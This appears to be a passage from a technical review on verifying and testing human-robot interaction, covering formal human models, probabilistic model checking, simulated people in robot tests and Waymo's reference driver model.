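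The laboratory tests also left out much of what happens in a real collision. Behrens and colleagues fixed the body part in place and gave volunteers sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before the impact. A worker who sees the robot arm coming may tense up or jump back into a shelf. Even if the robot stays below every contact limit, the worker may be hurt by hitting the shelf or become afraid to stand near the robot.

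### Recording how different people behave

Contact limits describe what a body can bear, but many other assumptions concern what people do and how long they take. The psychologists and human-factors engineers who know most about this rarely write formal models. In *RoboScene*, Hendry, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people in the robotics industry, including human-factors engineers, designers and software engineers, and found no standard way of describing human behaviour. They designed the RoboScene notation to fill this gap.

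A RoboScene diagram gives each person, robot and control device a vertical line and shows messages as arrows between the lines, with time running down the page. Hendry and colleagues chose this layout, the UML sequence diagram, because many engineers already use it and newcomers can follow it. They added several features for describing people:

- An arrow from a person's line back to itself represents a decision, such as whether a battery has enough charge.
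- A wait can have a minimum and a maximum. If an operator takes between two and five units of time, a proof has to hold for every value in that range.
- A deadline limits the total time for a group of steps.
- A set of diagrams can describe the same scenario for people with different traits, such as "fatigued" or "untrained".

The specialist doesn't need to write any mathematics, because Hendry and colleagues defined 41 rules for translating the diagrams automatically into tock-CSP, a mathematical language for processes that run at the same time, in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. Software engineers describe the robot's control program separately, in a notation such as RoboChart. The two models connect wherever a message in the diagram matches an input or output of the program, and a model checker then explores them together.

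Hendry and colleagues tried this on a drone that a mountain rescue team in the Brecon Beacons, Wales, uses to search for missing people. They started from a task analysis by the technology company Thales, which listed 121 tasks. Turning the analysis into diagrams exposed gaps before anyone ran a proof. The task "set return to home" matched nothing the drone could do, because the handheld controller stores the home position. The analysis also left out how long people take to make decisions, so a human-factors engineer supplied ranges for those times.

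The team then checked whether the search would always end within 170 time units after the drone started its flight plan. The first check failed, with a counterexample that took at least 171, because the software model had no time limits of its own. After experts supplied them, the check passed for all three versions of the crew: an ideal crew, one with an operator under pressure, and one with a fatigued operator.

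Another check tested whether each crew could match the fastest times expected of an ideal crew. The crew with the fatigued operator could not, because even the operator's shortest reaction time was too long. That crew still met the 170-unit limit, so the two checks together show how much slack the limit leaves for fatigue.

These results depend on an engineer's estimates of reaction times, which Hendry and colleagues say need separate validation. The model also represents fatigue only as slowness. Modelling a tired operator who overlooks someone on the screen would require an extra branch in the diagram, which the notation allows. Hendry and colleagues have not yet compared RoboScene with traditional methods, so its main demonstrated benefit is that using it led specialists and engineers to find and fill gaps in one task analysis.

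### Feeling safe, too much help and social failure

Pain is a private experience, but researchers could link it to a pressure because volunteers pressed a button when the pain began. The feeling of safety is harder to link to one physical quantity. *Perceived safety in physical human–robot interaction* (Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues, 2022) lists several related terms in the literature, including comfort, trust, stress, fear and anxiety. It describes measures based on questionnaires, bodily signals, observed behaviour and devices through which people report their feelings directly. These measures can disagree, for example when someone steps back from a robot but still reports feeling safe.

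Engineers can still write a substitute requirement. They could run trials at several speeds, find the highest speed at which 90% of participants report feeling safe, and require the arm to stay below that speed within a metre of a person. Kress-Gazit and colleagues expect that robots may need a considerable margin beyond physical safety before people see them as safe. The speed limit would hold only for similar people and a similar robot, and it could change if the arm were noisier or people had a month of practice with it.

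Over-assistance is difficult for another reason. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe rehabilitation robots that must keep a person upright but also stay out of the way, because patients benefit from doing the work themselves. Suppose a patient needs 300 newtons of upward force to stand and can supply 200. The robot should then add 100, which looks easy to write as a formula:

robot's force = force needed − force the patient can supply.

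Sensors in the handles measure the force the patient supplies, which may be less than the patient could supply. If the patient pushes with only 120 newtons, a robot that uses the measured force will add 180, and a patient who notices this has little reason to try harder. To meet the real requirement, the robot needs an estimate of the patient's ability, which can change between morning and evening and over months of treatment. A physiotherapist can judge this ability better than a formula that uses only the handle measurements.

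Social failures vary in seriousness. Kress-Gazit and colleagues contrast a robot that intrudes on someone's personal space, which may not matter much, with one that drops an object it is carrying with a person, which could affect their relationship for a long time. They propose ranking failures in a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Designers might agree that dropping the object is worse than standing too close, but not on whether interrupting someone is worse than blocking a doorway. Where the ranking is clear, a robot that could not avoid every failure could still choose the less serious one.

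### Formulas and human judgement

Some social requirements are specific enough to formalise. *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions*, by Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, uses automatic verification to help designers build social norms into a robot's behaviour and detect breakdowns in advance. For the corridor encounter in the previous section, the rule could be that if the robot and a person have both stopped, the robot moves aside within two seconds and waits. A model checker can test this rule in every modelled encounter, however rare. To write the rule, the team must also decide who should give way.

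Salehi Fathabadi argues in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* that such checks alone cannot create public trust, because trust changes with experience while a conventional proof uses a fixed description. A technically correct proof that users do not understand may also amount to "certification theater". Salehi Fathabadi proposes participatory verification, which would add affected people's values and changes in their trust to the formal model. The evidence so far is an illustrative case of coordination between autonomous vehicles. It shows that a formula can express changing trust, but not that the formula would match what passengers feel.

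The objection is strong for trust and comfort, where a robot can satisfy the formula and still frighten people. It is much weaker for the corridor rule, because anyone can see whether the robot moved aside. Engineers should formalise observable conditions that nearly everyone would want the robot to meet, and ask people to judge the rest. Those judgements also need a pass mark. For example, a team could decide before a trial to redesign the robot's approach if more than two of 20 participants step back from it. If the robot moves aside within two seconds every time and people still turn round and leave, the team should change the rule.

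## Putting a model of the person into a formal proof

To prove that a robot always gives way to a person in a corridor, an engineer needs a description of what the person might do. In model checking, this description is a second model, run alongside the robot's. It can allow the person to do anything, or it can be based on a task analysis, measured behaviour or a theory of how people tire. The choice determines what engineers can prove and how far the proof applies to real people.

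### A person as states and actions

A human model consists of states and the actions that move a person between them, as in the first section's example of a hand touching and gripping. Engineers can give a step a minimum and maximum time, as in RoboScene, or a probability, such as a 90% chance that the person obeys an instruction.

When the person presses a button, the models of the person and the machine change state in the same step, and the machine's display can determine what the person does next. A person model with three states and a robot model with four have up to 12 joint states. Every added detail multiplies the total, which is one reason human models are so simple.

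Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, give a clear example. They modelled an operator and a radiation therapy machine based loosely on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays, which need about 100 times the beam current. In X-ray mode, a part called the spreader must be in place to weaken the radiation. The safety requirement is that the beam never fires at X-ray power while the spreader is out of place. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, this becomes

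G ¬(beam fired ∧ X-ray power ∧ spreader out of place),

where G means "in every state of every run", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

The checker returns either "true" or a counterexample. If the model includes probabilities, engineers can set a threshold instead. For example,

P≥0.99 [F≤30 alarm noticed]

means that the person notices the alarm within 30 seconds with a probability of at least 0.99. A probabilistic checker can also return the probability itself. If the model leaves some choices open, it returns the lowest and highest probabilities that those choices allow.

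### A person who may do anything

The simplest human model lets the person make any input the machine accepts, at any time. If a safety property holds for this model, it holds for every sequence of those inputs, whether the user is trained, tired or careless. Engineers need no data about people to build the model, and Bolton and colleagues expect this approach to scale better than the alternatives.

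When the model places no limits on what the user can do, many properties fail for uninteresting reasons. A pilot can always crash an aircraft, so the checker will always find a way for the modelled pilot to crash it. Other counterexamples involve sequences of actions that nobody would perform, and they reveal little about what the person was trying to achieve. The approach therefore works best for properties that should hold whatever the user does.

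A model that allows a person to do anything also allows them to do nothing. This matters for requirements that something must eventually happen. For example, RoVer, the design tool that Porfirio and colleagues built to check robots against social norms, includes the norm that the robot ends every conversation with a farewell. This is written F Farewell, where F means "at some point". If the person never replies, the robot waits forever and violates the norm. The checker has to exclude such runs by assuming that people eventually respond.

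### Checking a designer's robot against social norms

A designer using RoVer assembles a conversation from ready-made blocks, such as greeting someone, asking a question or handing over a package. Each block contains the possible actions of both the robot and the person. The tool combines the blocks into one model and passes it to PRISM, the probabilistic checker that Webster and colleagues used for the BERT 2 handover. A typical norm is that the robot must not interrupt:

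G (human speaking → ¬robot speaking).

When a design violates a norm, the designer sees a message in plain English, sometimes with the location of the fault. Many of these messages are false alarms, because the checker reports every possible violation, however unlikely. Porfirio and colleagues plan to add probabilities for what people do, so designers can see how likely each violation is.

RoVer's evaluation involved nine students who had taken at least one semester of programming. Each student designed an information robot for the entrance of a university building, without the checker. Five students then saw the tool's list of violations, while the other four checked their designs by hand against a printed list of norms. The assisted students counted errors more accurately. After adjusting for design complexity, their counts differed from the true number by 0.13 on average, compared with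 0.31 for the other group. They also found errors easier to locate and understand.

The improvement in accuracy is unsurprising, because the assisted students could see the checker's results when they recorded their errors. They were not significantly faster, and their corrected designs were not significantly better. Their average workload score was higher, at 3.70 compared with 2.75 without assistance. Nine people are too few to rule out a useful benefit, but the study gives little evidence that the tool leads to better robots.

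Nobody interacted with the finished designs either, so the study did not test whether the norms were the right ones. Porfirio and colleagues cite earlier research on a hospital delivery robot that tried to get people's attention. Staff found this disruptive on a unit where they could not easily be interrupted, and friendly on another where they could. A proof that the robot follows one fixed rule would hold on both units, even though the rule would suit staff on only one of them.

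### Correct use plus a few mistakes

Task models restrict the person to a plausible procedure. Bolton and colleagues start from a task analysis like those described in the previous section and automatically translate it into input for a model checker. For the radiation machine, the operator selects the treatment, confirms the data on the screen and fires the beam once the display shows that it is ready. When the modelled operator always followed this procedure, the checker confirmed the safety property in under a second, after visiting 1,648 states.

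The method then adds errors automatically. At every step, the operator may skip the correct action, repeat it or do something else, up to a maximum number of errors set by the analyst. With one error allowed, the checker found the following counterexample:

1. The operator wants the electron beam but presses "X" for X-rays. The machine sets the beam to X-ray power and moves the spreader into place.
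2. The operator sees the wrong treatment on the screen and goes back.
3. The operator presses "E" for the electron beam. The spreader moves out, but the beam is still at X-ray power while it changes over.
4. The operator confirms the treatment, waits for the display to show that the beam is ready, and fires. The patient receives X-rays without the spreader.

The operator made one slip, noticed it and corrected it as the procedure allows. When Bolton and colleagues set the checker to ignore runs containing that slip, the property held, so no other single error in the model causes the overdose. They changed the design so the display shows "ready" only when the beam has reached the correct power. The new design satisfied the property with up to four operator errors.

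The number of states grows roughly exponentially with the number of errors the operator is allowed to make. The redesigned machine had 114,708 states with one error allowed. In a separate test, a task with only two steps exhausted 16 GB of memory when the operator had 16 possible actions and could make eight errors. Exponential growth soon uses up the extra memory that computers have gained since 2012. Bolton and colleagues recommend starting with one error and adding more as long as the computer can handle the larger model.

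The method also cannot represent some mistakes, such as acting too early or too late, which would matter for a person pulling on a cup. If the operator reaches a situation that the task model does not cover, the checker abandons that run, whereas a real operator might try something else or start again. A result of "true" therefore gives no assurance about what happens after that point.

Inserted errors describe what an observer would see, but not why the person made them. *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models* (Bolton and Bass, 2013) instead derives errors from the misuse of strategic knowledge, which in these task models means the conditions for starting, repeating or finishing an activity. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) adds error probabilities, so engineers can distinguish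 common errors from rare ones.

Cognitive models go further and represent the person's goals, beliefs and knowledge. They can reproduce errors such as walking away once the main goal is complete and leaving the original on a photocopier. However, they can only produce errors whose causes the modeller has included, and they can be very large. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) describes a driver model that had to be simplified before PRISM could check it. The simplified version records only which lane the car is in, so it does not distinguish a car drifting towards the edge of its lane from one in the middle.

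### Probabilities measured from drivers

Engineers can also estimate a model of a person from data. Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, recorded people in a driving simulator while a camera tracked their arms. An app prompted the drivers to answer calls or text, so the data included distracted driving. The researchers grouped similar moments by the road ahead and the driver's posture, and recorded how drivers steered over the next 1.2 seconds. If 20% of the paths in one group drifted off the road, the researchers set the probability of that outcome to 0.2 for that group.

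The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Sadigh and colleagues used it to calculate the probability that a driver would leave the road on a stretch with two bends. This probability was higher for distracted drivers and higher when there was an obstacle before the first bend. The three drivers whose results they report also had different habits. One often ended up in the left lane, and another rarely braked.

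Because the probabilities came from limited data, Sadigh and colleagues gave the checker a range for each one and calculated the worst case. They compared three versions:

- Single estimates with no range gave the lowest probability of leaving the road, which they considered too optimistic for judging danger.
- Simple intervals gave much higher probabilities, which they considered too cautious.
- Likelihood ranges, which include only combinations of probabilities that fit the data well enough, gave results in between.

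Sadigh and colleagues' "95% confidence" intervals extend 5% either side of the estimate, so 0.2 becomes 0.19 to 0.21 whether it comes from ten observations or 10,000. They are therefore not confidence intervals in the usual sense. The likelihood ranges do depend on the amount of data, but they shrink as the stated confidence rises, the reverse of normal practice. At "95%", these ranges are much narrower than true 95% confidence regions, so the results understate the uncertainty. The researchers also did not compare the calculated probabilities with new drives.

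*Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the same kind of model, a Markov chain built from a user study, to describe how drivers change their preferred level of automation during a journey. The researchers chose a simple chain to see how well it described the data, and left open a later move to more complex models. The chain's lack of memory may matter, because a driver who has just had a fright may avoid automation for the rest of the trip. The model would need a separate state to represent such drivers.

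### Fatigue and free choice

A group at the Politecnico di Milano models people who get tired and do not always follow instructions. An early version, in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), estimated the probability that a person would become exhausted while the robot was still moving. Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, describe a fuller model for robots that guide patients and fetch equipment in hospitals. Fatigue, F, runs from 0 for a rested person to 1 for an exhausted one, and changes as follows:

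walking: F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt)

resting: F(t) = F₀e^(−ρt)

Here F₀ is the fatigue at the start of the walk or rest, t is the time since then, and λ and ρ are the rates of tiring and recovery. If λ is 0.01 per second, a rested person's fatigue reaches 0.45 after a minute of walking. The model draws the rates at random from a distribution for the person's age and health.

The model represents the person's free choice in two ways. When the robot's controller tells the person to start or stop walking, the person obeys with a fixed probability. A random draw at regular intervals also determines whether the person starts or stops without being told.

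This model is too complex to explore exhaustively, so the group uses statistical model checking. The program simulates many random runs, counts how many satisfy the property and reports a range for the probability. For example, it estimated a 0.433 probability, plus or minus 0.05, that the robot would lead a person to a cupboard within 40 seconds.

To test such predictions, Lestingi and colleagues ran three scenarios a total of 337 times with a real wheeled robot in a university building, which took about 64 hours. In the cupboard scenario, the robot succeeded within 40 seconds in about half of the runs (an estimated rate of 0.500 ± 0.10). This result differed most from the model's prediction. With 75 seconds allowed, the predicted and measured success rates were both 0.95. In another scenario, the model predicted that a nearly empty battery would always cause failure, and all 107 runs failed.

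The experiments used a real robot and virtual people. The people's movements came from code generated from the same human model that had produced the predictions, although an operator could trigger unexpected actions. The close match is therefore good evidence about the robot, its battery and its communications, but provides almost no evidence about patients. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not conclusively prove that the model describes people accurately.

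An earlier test, in Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2021), *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, came a little closer to real behaviour by having a real user steer the virtual people through a simulated hospital corridor. The model predicted that the robot would serve two people within 70 seconds with a probability of at least 0.902, and 96.1% of the simulated runs succeeded. The researchers then made the second person start walking about 270 seconds late, as a doctor might after an interruption, and the mission failed because the robot's battery ran out. The model had not included such a long delay, so its predicted probability did not apply here. The researchers responded by starting the robot with its battery at 90% instead of 30%.

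The model can still help engineers compare plans. In one hospital scenario, a frail patient's predicted fatigue reached 0.60. Bringing that patient in first, which allowed a longer rest before the walk to the doctor, lowered the prediction to 0.38. *Model-Driven Development of Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, 2024) adds an algorithm that learns an updated human model from data collected during use. Engineers can then repeat the analysis.

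The model draws a new rate of tiring for each walk and makes a new random choice for each instruction. This assumes that a person who tires unusually fast on the first walk is no more likely than others in the same group to do so on the second. Real patients are probably more consistent, and the difference can change a result a great deal.

### An alarm that sounds three times

Suppose a person notices an alarm with a probability of 0.9, and the alarm sounds three times. If each chance is independent, the probability of missing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But if one person in ten can never hear the alarm and everyone else always does, repeating it makes no difference, and the probability of missing all three is 0.1, which is 100 times as high.

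The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which 5% of people never notice the alarm and the rest notice each alarm about 95% of the time.

| | Every chance independent | 5% never notice | 10% never notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice any one alarm | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Notice at least one of three | 99.9% | 95% | 90% |
| Notice the second after missing the first | 90% | 47% | 0% |

The average is 90% in all of these cases, so a user study that reports only the average cannot distinguish them. Researchers need to record each participant's responses in order and check how those who missed the first alarm respond to the second. With 100 participants, about ten should miss the first alarm. If about nine of those ten notice the second, the chances are probably independent. If none do, the same people are missing the alarm each time. With 20 participants, there is a 12% chance that nobody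 misses the first alarm, in which case the study cannot distinguish the cases.

The situation, rather than the person, may also cause missed alarms. Someone who misses three alarms while on the phone might hear all of them the next day, so researchers should test people on more than one occasion. Another sound can also mask an alarm. Bolton's *Using formal methods to engineer safe, secure, and resilient human-interactive systems* combines a model of medical alarms with a model of hearing to check whether one alarm can mask another. If both alarms repeat together, the masking may repeat too.

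The human model is simple to correct once researchers know which case applies. For the middle column, the engineer adds a branch at the start that gives the person a 5% chance of being unable to notice any alarm during that event. The checker then returns 0.95 instead of 0.999.

### From a measured probability to a range of results

The figure of 0.9 is an estimate. If 45 of 50 participants notice the first alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.78 to 0.97. Engineers should calculate with the whole interval. If the chances of noticing each alarm are independent, the probability of noticing at least one of three is between 0.9896 and 0.99996. The design comfortably meets a requirement of 0.99 at the measured value but just misses it at the bottom of the range, so the study was too small to show that the design meets the requirement.

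If the same people always miss the alarm, the range for all three is still 0.78 to 0.97, which is entirely below the range for independent chances. In this example, wrongly assuming independence causes a larger error than the small number of participants does, and recruiting more people without recording the order of their responses would not reveal the mistake.

In a calculation this simple, a higher chance of noticing always improves the result, so checking the two ends of the interval is enough. In a larger model, the worst case may lie inside the interval, and the checker has to search the whole range, as it did for Sadigh and colleagues' drivers. When a model contains many probabilities, setting them all to their worst values at once can be too pessimistic, which is one reason to use likelihood ranges calculated at a true 95% level.

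The plus or minus 0.05 in the Milan predictions comes from statistical model checking and reflects the limited number of simulated runs, with the assumptions about people held fixed. Running more simulations could reduce it to 0.005 without adding any knowledge about patients. Engineers should report the uncertainty about people separately, for example by repeating the analysis with the lowest and highest plausible chances that a patient obeys an instruction.

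### Applying the result to real people

If the model of the redesigned radiation machine is accurate, the proof covers any operator who follows the procedure with up to four of the modelled errors, but not one who makes a fifth error or acts too early. Even a model that lets the person do anything includes only the inputs that the engineer listed, so the proof does not cover pulling out the plug unless that is on the list.

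A probability calculated for a group of people may be very different from an individual's risk. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that engineers can reasonably use one model for all robots of the same type, but that there is no model of a "typical" human. In the middle column of the alarm example, the system works for 95% of people and never for the other 5%. If the 5% are mostly people with hearing loss, engineers should report the result for that group separately and add a flashing light or a vibrating wristband for them.

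Counterexamples depend less on the accuracy of the human model. Engineers can repeat the sequence of key presses on the real machine, with no patient present, and see whether the beam fires without the spreader. If it does, the fault is real, even if the model is wrong about why an operator would press those keys. User researchers can then find out how often operators press the wrong key and correct it, but the engineers can fix the machine without waiting for the answer.

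## Testing in simulation with simulated people

To test a robot's actual control program in simulation, an engineer needs a simulated person, a human model that acts inside the simulation. The engineer also has to decide what this person will do in each run, and different ways of deciding expose different faults.

### A testbench for handovers

*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) tests the handover program of BERT 2, the humanoid robot from the first section. The program has 212 Python statements. A person activates the robot by voice, and the robot picks up an object and holds it out. When the person speaks again, the robot checks whether their head is turned towards the object, their hand is near it and they are applying force to it. The robot should let go only if all three are true.

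The testbench uses coverage-driven verification, a method from microchip design. Engineers generate tests automatically, measure what the tests have exercised and aim new tests at whatever is missing. The testbench has four components:

- The test generator writes a script for the simulated person.
- The driver carries out the script by playing the voice commands and moving the person's head and hand, and it waits for the robot's response where necessary.
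- The checker monitors each requirement. For example, whenever the program closes the gripper, the checker looks up the position of the person's hand and records a failure if it is within 5 cm of the robot's.
- The coverage collector records which requirements, lines of code and combinations of human and robot behaviour each test reached.

The generator first chooses a sequence of abstract actions, such as "activate the robot", "wait", "say ready" and "look at the object". It then draws values for the details from set ranges, so the voice command might last five seconds and the wait two. This is simpler than searching for the order of the actions and the exact motions at the same time, and one abstract sequence can produce many different tests. The control program receives the simulated person's actions only through simulated sensors, as a real robot's program would through real ones.

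### Random people and cooperative people

Araiza-Illan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the abstract actions. Random generation puts them in any order, so the simulated person may ignore the handover protocol. Constrained generation is also random, except that the person always activates the robot. Model-based generation starts from a model in which the robot and the person both follow the protocol, although the person may walk away. A model checker finds a path through this model to a chosen event, and the person's actions along that path become the test.

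The table shows how often the tests checked four of the requirements, and how often the robot failed.

| Requirement | Random (100 tests) | Constrained (100 tests) | Model-based (4 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the object if all three readings are right | Never checked | Never checked | Checked in 2, no failures |
| Keep hold if any reading is wrong | Checked in 30, no failures | Checked in 94, no failures | Checked in 2, no failures |
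| Do not close the gripper near the person's hand | Checked in 46, 2 failures | Checked in 100, no failures | Checked in 4, no failures |
| Move slower than 250 mm/s in any collision with the person | Never checked | Never checked | Checked in 1, which failed |

In 200 random and constrained tests, the simulated person never took the object, because that requires following the whole protocol and getting all three readings right. The person took it in two of the four model-based tests, and one of the four also exposed a collision above the speed limit. But only the random tests exposed the gripper closing too near a hand. Tests generated on the assumption that the person cooperates may miss faults like this one. The robot also started too fast in all 204 tests, so any simulated person would have revealed that fault.

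Araiza-Illan and colleagues also listed 33 pairs of human and robot behaviour, such as a person who walks away and a robot that keeps hold of the object. Thirteen of these should be impossible if the program is correct. A new set of 100 random tests covered seven of the 20 possible pairs, and in 55 of those tests the person never activated the robot. Another 340 model-based tests, some with shorter time limits, covered the 13 possible pairs that the random tests had missed.

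Full coverage, like a proof, applies only to the behaviour that the engineers listed. The engineers also chose the ranges for the simulated person's movements. Engineers can instead tune a simulator to data from trials, as Webster and colleagues later did for BERT 2.

### A worker who provokes accidents

Random behaviour seldom leads to an accident, so some researchers steer the simulated person towards one. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, put a simulated worker into models of factory robot cells. At each step, the worker combines one of six walking movements with one of six postures, which gives 36 choices. A run lasts eight steps of 0.2 seconds, so there are about 2.8 trillion possible sequences. The researchers left out arm movements to keep this number from growing. Instead, the program checks whether an arm of standard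 length could touch the robot from where the worker stands, including by reaching round a fence.

A run ends in a hazard if the worker can touch the robot while it is moving fast enough to exceed the ISO/TS 15066 force limit for that part of the body. Huck and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search to find such runs. The algorithm builds a tree of the action sequences it has tried. At each branch, it either tries a new action or repeats one that has scored well, with some preference for actions it has seldom tried.

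A hazard earns a reward. A run that ends without one receives a penalty of 1/c, where c is the level of danger at the end of the run. If the worker is within 1.5 m of the robot but not touching it,

c = min((F / F_max) × e^(−d), 1),

where F is the estimated force if the two collided, F_max is the limit and d is the distance between them in metres. Suppose the force would just reach the limit. At a distance of half a metre, c is 0.61 and the penalty is about 1.6. If the worker is further away than 1.5 m, c is fixed at 0.01 and the penalty is 100. Later runs therefore tend to bring the worker closer to a fast-moving robot.

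People who had not worked on the method built six workplaces, each with a deliberate flaw. In one, a pressure mat stops the robot when someone steps on it, but the mat is too narrow, so a worker can walk round it and reach behind the fence. In another, two robots have separate laser scanners, so a worker who enters one scanner's zone stops only that scanner's robot and can still reach the other.

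Huck and colleagues made ten attempts to find the hazard at each workplace, with up to 320 runs per attempt. The tree search missed the hazard in one of the 60 attempts, and random behaviour missed it in seven. The tree search also needed fewer runs on average, for example 69 instead of 174 in the cell with two robots. For a collision with the worker's head, the averages were 83 and 116, but the number of runs varied so much between attempts that this difference could easily be due to chance.

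The one miss was in the cell with the narrow mat, where the search converged on a collision almost forceful enough to count and did not find a worse one. Huck and colleagues note that the method is also poorly suited to workplaces with several hazards, because it can keep finding the same one.

### Failures that differ from one another

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) look for a collection of severe and varied failures, because the worst possible scenario is often of little use to an engineer. For example, if a person guides a robot arm with a joystick, the worst user always pushes the wrong way, which is easy to predict and unlikely to happen.

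A robot arm helps a person reach one of two bottles on a table. The robot infers from the joystick movements which bottle the person wants and moves towards it autonomously. A scenario specifies where the bottles stand and how far the person's steering strays from a straight line at each of five points. The longer the robot takes to reach the correct bottle, the more severe the failure, up to ten seconds.

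To get variety, the researchers divide the scenarios into a grid, with 25 intervals for the distance between the bottles and 100 for the total steering error. An algorithm called MAP-Elites fills the grid:

1. Simulate 100 random scenarios.
2. Place each one in the cell that matches its bottle distance and steering error. If several belong in the same cell, keep only the slowest.
3. Pick a stored scenario at random, change it slightly and simulate the result.
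4. Store the new scenario if its cell is empty or if it is slower than the one already there. Then return to step 3.

After 10,000 simulations, MAP-Elites had filled 63% of the cells. Random sampling filled 48%, and a standard optimiser that looks for the single worst case filled 39%. Random sampling leaves some cells empty because five random errors usually add up to a moderate total, so it rarely produces a simulated person who steers almost perfectly.

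One of the most surprising failures involved such a person, who steered almost straight towards a bottle standing closely behind another. The robot stopped at the nearer bottle and stayed there. The program lowered the cost of a bottle once the arm came close to it, so it rated whichever bottle the arm was passing as very likely to be the user's target. Removing this part of the cost calculation solved the problem.

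Simulating 10,000 scenarios is practical when each lasts ten seconds, but slow when each takes several minutes. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict how a scenario would turn out. A search uses these predictions to find promising scenarios, the full simulator runs them, and the results become new training data. This method produced a better collection of failures than MAP-Elites in two of three settings, with no significant difference in the third.

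In the main task, a person puts labels on packages while a robot arm stamps them, and the arm tries to avoid the package the person is working on. In one failure, the robot headed for the nearest package, inferred late that the person was reaching for the same one, and had to go all the way back to another. In a second failure, the robot correctly inferred the person's goal, but its path took the arm close to its joint limits, and it had to stop and plan a new route.

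### Whether people would cause these failures

A search of this kind shows what would happen if someone behaved in a particular way. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of the failures they had found in simulation with a real robot arm by asking a person to copy the simulated movements. This confirms how the robot responds, but it doesn't show how often people move like that. They point out that a study in which people behaved freely would need very many participants, because the failures are rare.

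The simulated person can also make a failure look worse than it is. Fontaine and Nikolaidis programmed their user to push the joystick more gently as the arm approached the next point on its path, so the robot's own movement cancelled the push. When the user pushed as hard as possible, the arm came free. The cost calculation is still faulty, but a real user could reach the far bottle after struggling with the robot for a while.

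Some failures come from the simulator. Bhatt and colleagues' search exposed errors in the digital description of their robot that kept the simulated arm from reaching some positions the real arm could reach. Huck and colleagues' program counts a contact as hazardous even if the robot is moving away from the worker. They say a person must replay each hazard and decide whether it is realistic.

The search deliberately fills cells that few people would ever occupy, so a robot that fails in 30% of the grid's cells won't necessarily cause trouble for 30% of users.

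As with the radiation machine, engineers can apply a cheap remedy, such as a wider mat, straight away. Before paying for a more expensive one, they could have volunteers work in the cell with the robot switched off, and count how many walk round the mat. If none of 60 volunteers does, the true share of people who would could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence, which may be too high for a hazard that could break someone's arm.

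A user study can miss failures that depend on the setting. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a robot that helps to steam vegetables and performs well with every participant in a study, but then goes to a home where the stove is far from the sink. Before the robot is sold, a search could test it in thousands of simulated kitchen layouts, using behaviour recorded in the study as a starting point for the simulated cook.

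### A driver model as a yardstick

A model of a human can also set the standard that a machine has to meet. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compares its cars' responses to other road users' mistakes with those of a modelled driver who is attentive and unimpaired.

Such a model needs a response time, but in real traffic it is often unclear when to start measuring, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains. A car approaching from a side road may be visible long before it becomes clear that it won't give way. Waymo's researchers start measuring at the first sign that contradicts what the driver would expect. They also mark when the conflict has become plain, and call the time between these two moments the ramp-up time.

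They applied these definitions to recordings from a US study in which more than 3,000 people drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors in their daily lives. From 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes, they obtained this equation, in seconds:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time.

The model's driver responds after 0.63 seconds if the car in front brakes so hard that the danger is immediately obvious, and after 1.57 seconds if the danger takes two seconds to become obvious.

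The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so the equation explains only about 30% of the variation between individual events. It explained 62% of the variation in average response times across four driving-simulator studies that the researchers had not used to fit it. The best prediction was 0.94 seconds for an observed average of 1.04, and the worst was 2.36 for an observed 3.16. An older rule of thumb, which gives 1.25 seconds for every such event, would have been almost two seconds too low in the last case.

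The researchers left out drivers who were drowsy or looking away, which suits a model of an attentive driver. They also left out five events in which the driver did not respond. If any of those five drivers had been watching the road, the model overstates how reliable attentive drivers are.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used the model before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo ran the car's software in more than 13,000 simulated conflicts, including one in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked truck, and compared its collisions and serious injuries with those of the model driver. The software met the criteria for passing, which required it to do at least as well as the model driver in each of 35 groups of conflicts, as well as overall for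 vehicles and overall for pedestrians and cyclists.

The standard is demanding in some respects. The model driver tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and gets the best of the three results, whereas a real driver must choose one. Waymo also gives the model driver a faster response time in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake. But Waymo chose the settings itself, and the result depends on which conflicts the test includes. When Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated events derived from road testing, 106 were of a kind the test did not yet cover. Many involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added scenarios to cover them.

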